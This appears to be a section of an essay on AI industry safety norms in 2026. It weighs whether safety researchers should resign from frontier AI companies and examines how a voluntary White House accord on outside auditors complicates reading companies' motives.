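The day before OpenAI announced the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), a post urging safety-minded staff to quit the leading companies. The argument has some force. These companies need scarce experts, and a respected safety researcher gives an employer credibility whether or not management takes their advice. People who leave can speak more freely and work for evaluators, universities or governments. If enough of them leave for the same stated reason, management learns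 that its conduct is driving staff away.

Resignations also remove people who would object to the next risky decision. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees would resist an unsafe release. If half of those 200 resign and nobody replaces them, their share of the staff falls from 20 percent to 11 percent. New recruits may lower it further, since people worried about the company are less likely to apply. The remaining staff have less reason to expect disapproval from colleagues. Outsiders rarely learn about a dangerous plan early enough to stop it. Anthropic's safety staff could warn Amodei about Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release only because they worked there.

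Earlier departures from OpenAI had mixed effects. Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021, which gave careful researchers another employer and helped spread safety frameworks. Anthropic also became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that it had put products ahead of safety culture, then joined Anthropic. Moves like his probably concentrate cautious researchers in a single company, which may be the wrong result if the risk depends on the least careful developer.

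Departures are more likely to strengthen the profession's norm when people explain them publicly, when colleagues elsewhere respond and when the company has trouble replacing those who leave. Coxon explained his departure publicly, and Hubinger's support partly met the second condition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Coxon urged other researchers to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning. Staff who threaten to leave together over a specific decision might have more influence than the same number leaving one at a time.

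For now, the effect of resignations on companies is easier to predict than their effect on the profession. A company immediately loses a critic, but any change in what researchers elsewhere expect of one another will take longer to appear, and the resignations of 2026 are only a few months old.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Amodei says the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due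 by 31 January 2027.

These deadlines make it hard to tell why a company acts. If OpenAI hires an auditor in December, it may be keeping Altman's promise, following an expectation that has developed among researchers, or doing what the White House asked. The accord is voluntary, but after June's export order against Anthropic, companies may think it unwise to refuse.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators 17 days before the accord, so the signed text cannot have caused the decision. However, the pressure had begun earlier. By mid-July, Washington had twice restricted or delayed access to leading models (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), and the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all calling for regulation. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reported on OpenAI's talks with officials the same month. Anthropic may have decided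 to go first because it expected to have to accept evaluators eventually.

Government pressure can also work against caution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. The administration wants companies to check their models but not to fall behind, so a company could satisfy it by auditing all its models without slowing development.

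Researchers studying the companies after September 2026 will therefore learn most from conduct the accord does not cover. Hiring an auditor by the deadline will reveal little about norms. It would be much stronger evidence of a norm if a company, without any official asking, delayed a profitable model its auditors had approved, and researchers at rival companies then pressed their own employers to do the same.
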